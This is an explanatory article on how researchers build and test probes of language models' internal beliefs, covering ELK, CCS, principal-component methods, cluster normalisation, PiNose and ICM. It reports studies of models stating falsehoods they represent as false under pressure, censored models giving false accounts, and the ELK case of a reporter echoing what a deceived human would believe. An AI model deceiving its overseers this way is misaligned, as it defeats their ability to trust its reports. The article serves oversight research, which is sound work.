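# How to build reliable probes of language model beliefs, and where the methods fail

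## What a belief probe is and why it is hard to check

A belief probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and estimates whether the model represents a given statement as true. The technique comes from image recognition. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the internal states of two vision networks to predict image classes, and how Azaria and Mitchell applied the method to language models in 2023 to predict whether statements were true. AI safety researchers took an interest because a reliable probe would let people compare what a model writes with what it has computed. Several probes now separate true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but it is much harder to establish whether they do so by detecting what the model takes to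 be true, especially for questions that people cannot answer themselves.

### Activations, layers and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and computes 4,096 activations per token at each one.

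A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w the vector of weights and b the bias. As an invented example, suppose the activation has only three entries and training has produced w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The model processes "Paris is in France", and the activation at the last token is h = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6). The weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.7, the bias lowers it to 1.2, and σ(1.2) gives a probability of about 0.77. For "Paris is in Japan" the activation might be (−0.3, 0.9, 0.2). The weighted sum is then −1.4, the bias lowers it to −1.9, and the probability is about 0.13.

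Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. Researchers like linear probes because such a simple classifier can do little reasoning of its own, so if it succeeds, the model had probably done most of the reasoning already. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical method. For each question, the researchers take one correct and one incorrect answer and record the activation at the final token. They train a separate probe on each layer and keep the layer that does best on held-out questions. The best layer is often near the middle of the model. Bürger and colleagues, whose work *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, reached 94% accuracy on clear-cut true and false statements using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some pre-processing.

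Many probes use two activations per question. The researcher writes the question once with "Yes" appended and once with "No", so that exactly one version of this "contrast pair" is true. The two activations differ partly because of which answer is correct, and partly just because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the second difference, in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) follow the usual practice of subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. The aim is for most of the remaining difference to reflect which answer is correct.

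Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two true statements score 0.77 and 0.60 and two false ones score 0.65 and 0.13, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to the probe's bias term would not affect it. But the change would push every probability close to 1, and a user who accepted everything above 0.5 would then accept every false statement.

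### Why not simply ask the model?

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the open research group EleutherAI, calls variations on "ask the model what it thinks" the most common way to find out what a model believes. But a model's answer can differ from what the model represents internally, for very different reasons.

Models learn from people, and people get things wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that training text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts seven years of bad luck for anyone who breaks a mirror, because that is how such texts usually continue. The post suggests that the same model would probably call the belief a superstition if asked directly. According to *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), early tests found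 that larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often, but this trend has since reversed. Later training on human judgements also introduces errors. Canavan and colleagues cite evidence that models can copy their labellers' mistakes or write false claims that human raters would score highly.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot is always playing some character, even when it acts as a helpful assistant. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. Sturgeon and colleagues then applied a truth probe to claims that the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On a scale where 0 is the average false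 statement and 1 the average true one, the training raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05. A different kind of training, which makes a model broadly malicious, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. So the probe does not simply track what the model has learned to write. These results are evidence about belief only if the probe measures belief, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track something related, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

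Finally, a model can assert what it represents as false. Ren and colleagues asked 30 models neutral questions to get their ordinary answers, then asked about the same matters in prompts that gave the models a reason to state a falsehood. Across the ten models they list, all from 2025 or earlier, the share of cases in which a model contradicted its ordinary answer ranged from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2). The study used no probe and counted a model's consistent answer in the absence of pressure as its belief. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that nobody had set up for research. Qwen3 models, from a Chinese developer, often give false accounts of the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but sometimes answer correctly, which indicates that they have the information. Probes trained on unrelated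 true and false statements helped to flag the false accounts. Asking the same model to grade its own reply was about as accurate but took more compute.

That last finding raises the question of how much probes add to what the outputs already contain. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, think they add quite a lot. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and compared how well a probe and the model's own output probabilities ranked correct answers above wrong ones. The probe did better in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

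*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a larger gap. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign medical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written replies identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The study subtracts the second number from the first, but the two aren't comparable, because a detection rate depends on the model's threshold for calling a case hazardous, while AUROC doesn't depend on any single threshold.

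*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that a model's output scores can contain information that its answers do not reveal. The study asked a very small model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The model also computes a numerical score for each possible next word, and the gap between its scores for YES and NO gave an AUROC of 0.89 without a probe. These scores ranked the conclusions well, but the cut-off between YES and NO was in the wrong place. Correcting it with a single constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model about thirteen times larger, the probe's lead over the output scores shrank to 0.008. These results come from logic puzzles with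 one-word answers, so they do not refute Gekhman and colleagues, who also compared their probe with output probabilities. Still, a probe should at least beat the model's own output scores before anyone credits it with finding hidden knowledge.

### What is true, what the model represents as true, and what it says

A probe's score could depend on the facts, the model's representation of the facts, or the model's output. Ren and colleagues distinguish these in their definitions. A model is accurate when its belief matches the truth, and it lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement.

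Shanahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which therefore names France as the reigning champion. Its output matches what it represents, and both are out of date. If the probe is right, the model that plays Darwin is different because its output has changed while its representation has stayed roughly the same.

A good belief probe on the outdated football model should score "France are the reigning champions" as true, but a test that grades the probe against the facts will count this as an error. This mismatch is unavoidable because people can label statements as true or false, but nobody has a list of what a model represents as true. Researchers work around this by choosing statements so easy that a competent model almost certainly has them right. The facts and the model's beliefs then match, so these statements can't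 show which of the two the probe tracks.

Shanahan and colleagues hold that it makes little sense to say a chatbot literally has beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what their probes and behavioural tests measure, without claiming that the model literally believes anything. This shorthand is sufficient for probing.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The best-known statement of what could go wrong is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's locks and traps. The system is built around a predictor, which takes a camera feed and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through possible plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks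 good to people.

Some plans produce a good video because the diamond is safe, while others produce the same video because someone has tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. To predict the video correctly under a plan of the second kind, the predictor must somehow have inferred that the tampering will happen. The problem of getting this information out of the predictor is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

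The natural remedy is to add a second output to the predictor, which ARC calls the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter is trained on those and then used on the rest, in the hope that it will still answer honestly. This approach is called easy-to-hard generalisation.

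Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training could produce. The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. The human simulator takes only the video and the plan, and works out what a human would conclude from them. For the question about the diamond, their answers are:

| What happens | What the camera shows | What the labeller believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
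|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | It is gone | No | No |
| A robber takes it and fakes the image | A diamond | It is there | No | Yes |

The training set consists of situations like those in the first two rows. Both reporters answer these perfectly, so nothing in the data favours the honest one. The third row is the one that matters to the owner of the diamond. Adding it to the training set would not help if the labeller has been fooled, because the label would then be "Yes" and training would push towards the human simulator. This failure does not require any intent to deceive. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* stresses that the human simulator does its own reasoning, roughly as people do, and never uses the predictor's conclusions.

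A linear probe is probably too simple to simulate a human by itself, but it could act as a human simulator by using the language model's own representation of what humans think. The same essay suggests that the predictor may contain such a representation, and that it may be easier to extract than the full truth. A language model trained on human writing is likely to form one. The probe would then act as a human simulator if its weight vector picked out that feature instead of the one for truth.

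It is still unclear how likely this is in practice. The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work even in the worst case. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem unsolved by that standard, but said that such situations might never arise.

### How researchers build a probe, and where checking stops

The change from the first two rows of the table to the third is a distribution shift, meaning that people use the probe on examples that differ from those it was trained on. Even small shifts can make a probe fail. Levinstein and Herrmann found that early truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, identify two shifts that a useful probe must handle: from questions that are easy for people to questions that are hard for them, and from settings where the model answers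 truthfully to settings where it does not.

No single technique guards against all of this, so a careful builder would combine several, in roughly this order:

1. Write contrast pairs and look for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities summing to one. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) does this without labels.
2. Collect statements that people can label with confidence, and train a probe on the labels.
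3. Put the two together, so that the probe has to fit the labels and also stay consistent on questions without labels.
4. Test the probe on topics, phrasings and situations that were absent from its training.
5. Where it fails, gather new labels there, retrain it and test it again.

Labelling, testing and relabelling all require someone who knows the right answer. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run their experiments on questions that defeat human experts, because they would have had no way to score the results. Instead, they ranked questions with known answers by difficulty and used the hardest quarter as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check. Good performance on that quarter is encouraging, but applying the result to questions beyond human reach, where probes are most needed, is an extrapolation, and a human simulator would pass all the same tests.

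## Training a probe on consistency without human labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) is the best-known attempt to train a belief probe without human labels of which statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) started from the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the correct answer to a clear-cut question. If a model represents truth in its activations, the probabilities that a probe reads there for a statement and its negation should add up to one. They expected few other features to behave this way, so a probe that followed this rule on many questions would probably have found the model's representation of truth.

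Other researchers have since shown that many features satisfy the consistency rule. CCS is still used, however, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) bases its measurements on the original CCS loss.

### How CCS works

CCS trains on contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A pair built from a film review might end in "positive" and "negative".

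The researcher first centres the activations by subtracting the average of each group, the texts ending in "Yes" and the texts ending in "No". Without this step, a probe could give probability 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text. The two probabilities would always add up to one, but the probe would only be detecting the last word. Subtraction gives both groups the same average, so a linear probe can no longer tell them apart in this way.

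The probe then turns the two centred activations into two probabilities: p+ that the "Yes" version is true, and p− that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the weights and the bias to reduce the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = (p+ − (1 − p−))² + min(p+, p−)²

The first part is the consistency term and the second is the confidence term. Some examples show what they do:

| p+ | p− | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
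|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The consistency term penalises the probe for calling a statement and its negation both true or both false, but a probe could satisfy it by assigning 0.5 to every statement. The confidence term rules that out by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards 0. If it were the only term, a probe could assign 0 to everything. The combined loss reaches zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

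To answer a question, CCS averages p+ with 1 − p−, since both estimate the probability that the answer is "Yes". For the pair (0.8, 0.3) this gives (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75.

A high output from the probe could mean either "Yes" or "No". The pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both have a loss of 0.01, so a probe that gets every answer right and a probe that gets every answer wrong can have the same training loss. CCS sorts the questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy both ways on each test set and reported the higher figure, which requires the test labels.

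They also described a way to settle the sign without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in different groups, exactly one of them is true, so "A and B" must be false, and the group it joins is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used such combinations to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*. Someone who has a few reliable labels can use those to settle the sign instead.

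### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models, including T5, GPT-J and DeBERTa, and on ten datasets, with tasks ranging from judging the sentiment of reviews to choosing the more plausible ending of a story. They took up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with equal numbers of both answers, and used 60% for training and the rest for testing. They trained the probe from ten random starting points and kept the version with the lowest loss.

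The researchers mainly compared CCS with "zero-shot" answers, where they asked the model a question and took the answer to which it assigned the higher probability. Moving the cut-off so that half of the answers fell on each side raised the average zero-shot accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. CCS reached 71.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. These averages leave out the model T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

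CCS's four-point lead over zero-shot answers varied by model. On T5, CCS scored 71.5% against 58.8% for zero-shot, but on RoBERTa it scored 62.1% against 64.3%. Choosing the sign using the test labels also helps CCS slightly. A probe that guessed at random on 400 questions would score about 52% on average, because the reported figure can never fall below 50%. The choice makes little difference to the score of a probe well above chance, but it means the reported accuracies don't come from a wholly unsupervised method.

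AI safety researchers were more interested in whether CCS could find the right answer when the model's output was wrong than in its four-point gain. To test this, Burns and colleagues put seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt, including one answer that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. This barely affected most of the models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

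This suggests that the probe reads knowledge the output doesn't reflect, though two other results from the same study call for caution. Correct answers in the added text had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have affected the model more than the falsehoods did. CCS also stayed accurate only on activations from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the input. On activations from the part that writes the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

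Other tests gave CCS clearer support. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. It had therefore learned more than a quirk of one task, such as which answer is more common. In another test, a version of DeBERTa had outputs that identified whether a review was positive with only 71.6% accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7% on the same model.

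Some probes did well after training on a single contrast pair, although results varied widely between datasets. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature, meaning it shows strongly in the activations and is easy to find. But relying on salience is also a weakness in an unsupervised method, because another feature may be more salient than truth.

### The first principal component

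A simpler method from the same study replaces the CCS loss with principal component analysis. For each question, the researcher subtracts the centred "No" activation from the centred "Yes" activation. The researcher then finds the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. Questions with a positive score along this direction form one group, and those with a negative score form the other. Like CCS, this method does not determine which group is "Yes".

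It is not obvious why the direction of greatest variation should have anything to do with truth. The intuitive reason is that the two texts in a pair are almost identical, except that one is true and the other false. EleutherAI gives a more exact reason. Let s+ and s− be the scores that a direction gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions. The variance of their difference is:

Var(s+ − s−) = Var(s+) + Var(s−) − 2 Cov(s+, s−)

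Var (the variance) measures how widely the scores spread. Cov (the covariance) is positive when the two scores rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls. The total is therefore large when the scores spread widely and a high score for one version goes with a low score for the other. The wide spread corresponds to the confidence term in CCS, and the negative covariance to the consistency term.

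For example, one direction might give the "Yes" and "No" versions of one question scores of 1 and −1, and those of a second question scores of −1 and 1. The differences between the versions are 2 and −2, and their variance is 4. Another direction, which responds only to the topic, might give both versions of the first question a score of 1 and both versions of the second a score of −1. Both differences are then 0, and so is their variance. Taking differences removes whatever the two versions share, so the method favours directions that give a statement and its negation opposite scores, even though it doesn't explicitly require this.

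The method averaged 70.1%, only 1.1 points less than CCS. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, obtained similar results on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. The principal-component method and k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting data into groups, both performed well and varied less between runs than CCS. They cite an argument by Scott Emmons that much of CCS's performance comes from the contrast pairs and that its loss may not matter much.

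Consistency may still matter, because the principal-component method also rewards it. A follow-up project at EleutherAI varied the weight of each part of the objective to separate their effects. Rewarding variance helped, but rewarding negative covariance made the probes slightly worse on average across all layers of the models. All the effects were small, so the project mainly gives reason to doubt that refining the consistency requirement will help much. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) instead tries to repair the requirement. It argues for a relative definition of consistency, which makes the objective completely linear and lets researchers solve for the directions rather than search for them.

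The variance formula also suggests why the balance of answers might matter. Suppose truth adds 2 to the difference when the right answer is "Yes" and subtracts 2 when it is "No". With equal numbers of each, truth contributes a variance of 4. If 90% of the right answers are "Yes", it contributes only 1.44, and an unrelated feature may then contribute more. All the datasets in the 2022 study were balanced. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced training data can make CCS and similar methods fail. A researcher who has no labels cannot directly check the balance.

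### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth, because a probe that tracks any yes-or-no property of the question can reach the lowest possible loss, zero. For example, a probe could output p+ = 1 and p− = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and p+ = 0 and p− = 1 when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, but the averaged answer indicates only whether the number of letters is even.

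A real probe never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with intermediate probabilities. Given any trained probe and any yes-or-no property, one can replace each of the probe's probabilities p with 1 − p wherever its answer disagrees with the property. For example, the pair (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.2, 0.7). The altered probe's answers then match the property, and its loss is the same as before.

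This second proof requires a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term is small only when p+ or p− is near 0, which arbitrarily favors low probabilities. For example, a probe that had to output the same number every time would have the lowest loss at 0.4. The corrected term uses the smallest of p+, p−, 1 − p+ and 1 − p−, so that (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7) both have a loss of 0.05.

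The proofs show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but a linear probe can only use properties that the model represents along some direction. Very few models are likely to have a direction for whether the number of letters is even. In a separate post about the work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that the burden of proof is on those who expect linear probes to find knowledge, since nobody has given a theoretical reason why the probes would find it and not many other things as well. If CCS works, it works because truth happens to be prominent in the activations, and only experiments can show whether it is.

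In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews from IMDb. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, with the same word in both versions of a pair. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy at classifying the reviews' sentiment, which is chance. The principal-component method and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word, and CCS did the same from many of its 50 random starting points. A probe trained on labels still worked well, so the information about sentiment was still there but was less salient than the added word.

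This result is puzzling at first. A probe that simply detected "Banana" would give both versions of a pair the same probability, and the consistency term would penalise it heavily. In the discussion below the post by Farquhar and colleagues, a reader raised this objection. The reply was that the probe had learned a combination of the added word and the answer:

| How the text ends | Contains "Banana" | Output of the learned probe |
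|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | Yes | 1 |
| "negative. Banana" | Yes | 0 |
| "positive. Shed" | No | 0 |
| "negative. Shed" | No | 1 |

The two versions of each pair get opposite outputs, so the loss is low. Centring, which subtracts each group's average, does not remove the feature either, because the "positive" and "negative" texts have the same average. In each group, half of the texts have an output of 1 and half have an output of 0.

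Truth is also a combination of this kind, because it depends on both the label in the statement and the sentiment of the review. The "positive" version is true for a good review and false for a bad one, and the "negative" version is the reverse. A stronger form of centring that removed every such combination would therefore remove truth too. The reader was not fully convinced, and replied that it would be shocking if language models stored such combinations for features in general. The defender of the result agreed that the general claim was speculation.

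### Whose opinion does the probe report?

Real texts often mention what somebody thinks, but are unlikely to have "Banana" added by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore inserted a sentence about a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and chose her opinion at random. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. On a version of T5 that had been instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests), the probes predicted Alice's opinion clearly only when the text repeated it several times.

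A subtler test used passages about various topics, half of them about companies. The prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always names the wrong topic when a text is about a company. It never gave her answer for the passage being tested, so a probe could report her view only if the model had inferred it. The CCS probes on Chinchilla differed only in their random starting points, and almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while staying fairly accurate on the other topics. The principal-component method and k-means mostly gave the right topic, as did all the methods on the instruction-tuned T5.

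Even the choice of an ordinary prompt made a difference. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods did poorly on Chinchilla with a plain prompt and better with one that asked the model to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. The effect was less systematic in the other models. Such an instruction should not matter if the probes were reading a stable record of what the model takes to be true. A researcher without labels would probably also struggle to tell which prompt gives the better probe.

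These experiments are directly relevant to the human simulator, the reporter that states what a person would believe. Burns had hoped that only a few features would pass the consistency check, so that researchers could examine them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues think there will be many, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Each of these sets of beliefs can be roughly consistent, so a feature that passes the check may represent any of them instead of the model's own beliefs. A stricter check would have the same problem if these other sets of beliefs also passed it.

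The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence that salient words can mislead CCS. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the test with Alice's stated opinion, the probe may have represented no belief and detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text. They also report in their post that they tried and failed to show CCS detecting a political group's beliefs from a set of related statements. The probes were inaccurate and inconsistent, possibly because Chinchilla was not capable enough or because the code had a bug. The test with the anti-capitalist Alice remains the best evidence that a probe can detect a simulated person's view, and it gave a clear result in one model.

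Farquhar and colleagues also question whether models have consistent beliefs. Keeping a large set of probabilities consistent takes enormous computation, and they doubt that even very capable systems will manage it. If so, consistency is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a feature to be what the model believes. In a poll among themselves, they put the chance that CCS will be directly useful for alignment below 5%. They were about 70% confident that the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency would not be directly useful.

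### Cluster normalisation

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a way to stop added words like "Banana" and "Shed" from distracting the probe. The method first averages the two activations in each pair. This cancels most of what differs between the two versions, including which one is true, and keeps what they share, such as the added word. The method then clusters these averages. If the added word is the most salient shared feature, one cluster will contain the "Banana" questions and the other the "Shed" questions. The researcher centres and rescales the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster, then trains an unsupervised probe as before.

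The table above shows why this should work. Among the "Banana" texts, every "positive" version has an output of 1 and every "negative" version has an output of 0. Within that cluster, the unwanted feature matches the final answer, so centring removes it. Centring doesn't remove truth, because each cluster contains both good and bad reviews.

The repair depends on the distraction being constant within each cluster of questions. The anti-capitalist Alice's answers do not meet this condition, even if the algorithm neatly separates the passages about companies from the others. Within the company cluster, her answer is always the opposite of the true one, so it varies from passage to passage just as much as the truth does. Centring leaves both in place, and since CCS cannot determine the sign, nothing in the cluster indicates whether the probe is reporting Alice's answer or the right one.

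### Using consistency to produce labels

CCS looks for consistency in the activations, while other methods look for it in the model's answers, turn the result into labels, and train on these labels as if a person had written them.

In *Transferable and Efficient Non-Factual Content Detection*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) present PiNose, which uses this approach to train a probe. They wrote a few questions by hand and had Llama 2 7B generate many more. The model answered each question several times, with varied prompts and some randomness in its choice of words. It then compared the answers two at a time and judged whether they agreed. It repeated each comparison with different examples in the prompt, and a majority vote settled the result. The researchers labeled answers "true" if they agreed with most of the others and "false" if they conflicted with most of them, and discarded cases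 without a clear majority.

They trained a small two-layer probe on 20,000 of these labelled answers, using activations from the middle of the same model. The model only has to generate answers for comparison once, before training. Afterwards the probe can check a new answer without the model generating any others.

On three sets of factual questions, PiNose reached AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.84. SelfCheckGPT, which generates and compares several answers to each question, reached about 0.77 on all three. A probe trained on human labels reached between 0.69 and 0.76, but its training data consisted of statements without questions, so the test format was new to it. On new statements like those in its training data, it scored 0.902 and PiNose scored 0.866. Zhang and colleagues have therefore shown that many automatic labels can be more useful than fewer human labels when only the automatic ones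 match the test format, but not that automatic labels are better in general.

Agreement also measures what the model usually says, which may not be what it believes. If most of a model's answers repeat the same false account, as Qwen's may on the Tiananmen protests, PiNose will label that account true and train the probe to do the same. The method is better at detecting guesses, which tend to vary, than falsehoods the model states consistently.

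### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a more ambitious method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that fit together in the model's own judgement, and gives every possible set D a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts the contradictions among the labels, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled "true". P(D) measures "mutual predictability". It is the sum, over all examples, of the log probability that the model gives to an example's label when shown all the other labelled examples. The constant α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

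Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. The claims in the first pair disagree about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and those in the second about whether cheating on a software test or writing correct code is more harmless. To avoid contradictions, exactly one claim in each pair must be labelled true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The set that labels honesty and correct code as more harmless scores highest, because a model that has learned the concept of harmlessness can predict the labels for one pair from those for the other. ICM also deals with the sign problem, because it uses the words "True" and "False", whose meaning the model has already learned, whereas CCS produces two unnamed groups.

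There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one gradually. It starts with about eight examples and gives them random labels. At each step it picks an example, assigns the label to which the model gives the highest probability given the others, and resolves any contradictions this causes. If the score improves, ICM keeps the change. If the score falls, ICM keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in the score (a negative number) and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, ICM would accept a drop of 5 points about 61% of the time at the first step but only about 2% of the time at the thousandth. Accepting drops early on lets the search escape from a poor starting point.

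Once the search has finished, the researchers fine-tune the language model on the labels or put many labelled examples into its prompt. This is an important difference from CCS, which trains only a small probe and leaves the model alone. Wen and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca). The table gives the accuracies in per cent:

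| Task | CCS probe | Model trained on ICM labels | Model trained on external labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The external labels came from the benchmarks for the first two tasks and from crowd workers for Alpaca. The researchers helped CCS by reporting results for its best layer and better sign, but ICM had a larger advantage because it could use the whole model to make the final judgement. The table therefore shows which complete procedure works better, but not whether mutual predictability is a better guide to truth than the CCS loss.

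ICM also did well on a task that people find hard: telling which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. People were right 60% of the time. A model trained on ICM's labels reached about 80%, as did one trained on the correct labels, while one trained on people's guesses did worse. This is one of the few tests in which an unsupervised method clearly surpassed its human labellers, but the researchers could measure this only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

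Fabien Roger, one of the study's co-authors, tried a small version of the idea with a linear probe in place of the full model. He looked for a contradiction-free set of labels that a probe could learn from some of the examples and predict on the rest. On Llama 2 13B, with 100 unlabelled training examples, the resulting probe was about as good as one trained on the correct labels, except on a set of news topics. He used the correct labels to choose the sign, as is done with CCS. He later reported that CCS did roughly as well in such simple settings, and suggested that both methods work in much the same way, by finding labels that a probe can separate by a wide margin. If he is right, much of ICM's lead over CCS in the table may come from training the whole model.

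It is also unclear how much mutual predictability contributes. Wen and colleagues consider it the main reason for their results. When they removed the check for contradictions, the search almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA. A follow-up paper by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested simpler algorithms that left out mutual predictability, although some may still have favoured it indirectly. This work made Roger, who took part in it, more sceptical that mutual predictability is essential.

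Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the objections that Farquhar and colleagues raised against CCS. It does rule out labels that follow no pattern the model can recognise. But the opinions of a person with a consistent outlook, including the mistaken ones, are also easy to predict from one another. ICM can therefore still settle on a concept other than truth. It also cannot find a concept that the model does not already associate with the task. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this second limit with a set of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because the model did not associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem.

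The reverse case, in which the wrong concept is the salient one, is more worrying for a belief probe. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their simple techniques may fail where people hold a consistent and salient belief that is wrong. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets seldom contain such cases, and so make unsupervised methods look more reliable than they are.

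## Training a probe on labelled examples

Labels let a researcher choose which concept the probe is trained to detect, instead of hoping that truth is the most salient one. They also determine which output means "true". But the trained probe is useful only if it works on statements that nobody has labelled.

### Logistic regression and the difference of means

Logistic regression, the usual method, adjusts the weights w and the bias b to minimise this loss:

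average of log(1 + e^(−y(w · h + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here y is +1 for a statement labelled true and −1 for one labelled false. In the invented example from the first section, the weighted total for "Paris is in France" was 1.2. The statement adds 0.26 to the sum if its label is "true" and 1.46 if its label is "false", so training pushes true statements towards high totals and false ones towards low totals. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. An activation often has more entries than there are training statements. A linear probe can then fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its accuracy on statements left out of training is informative.

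The second method needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

w = μ_true − μ_false

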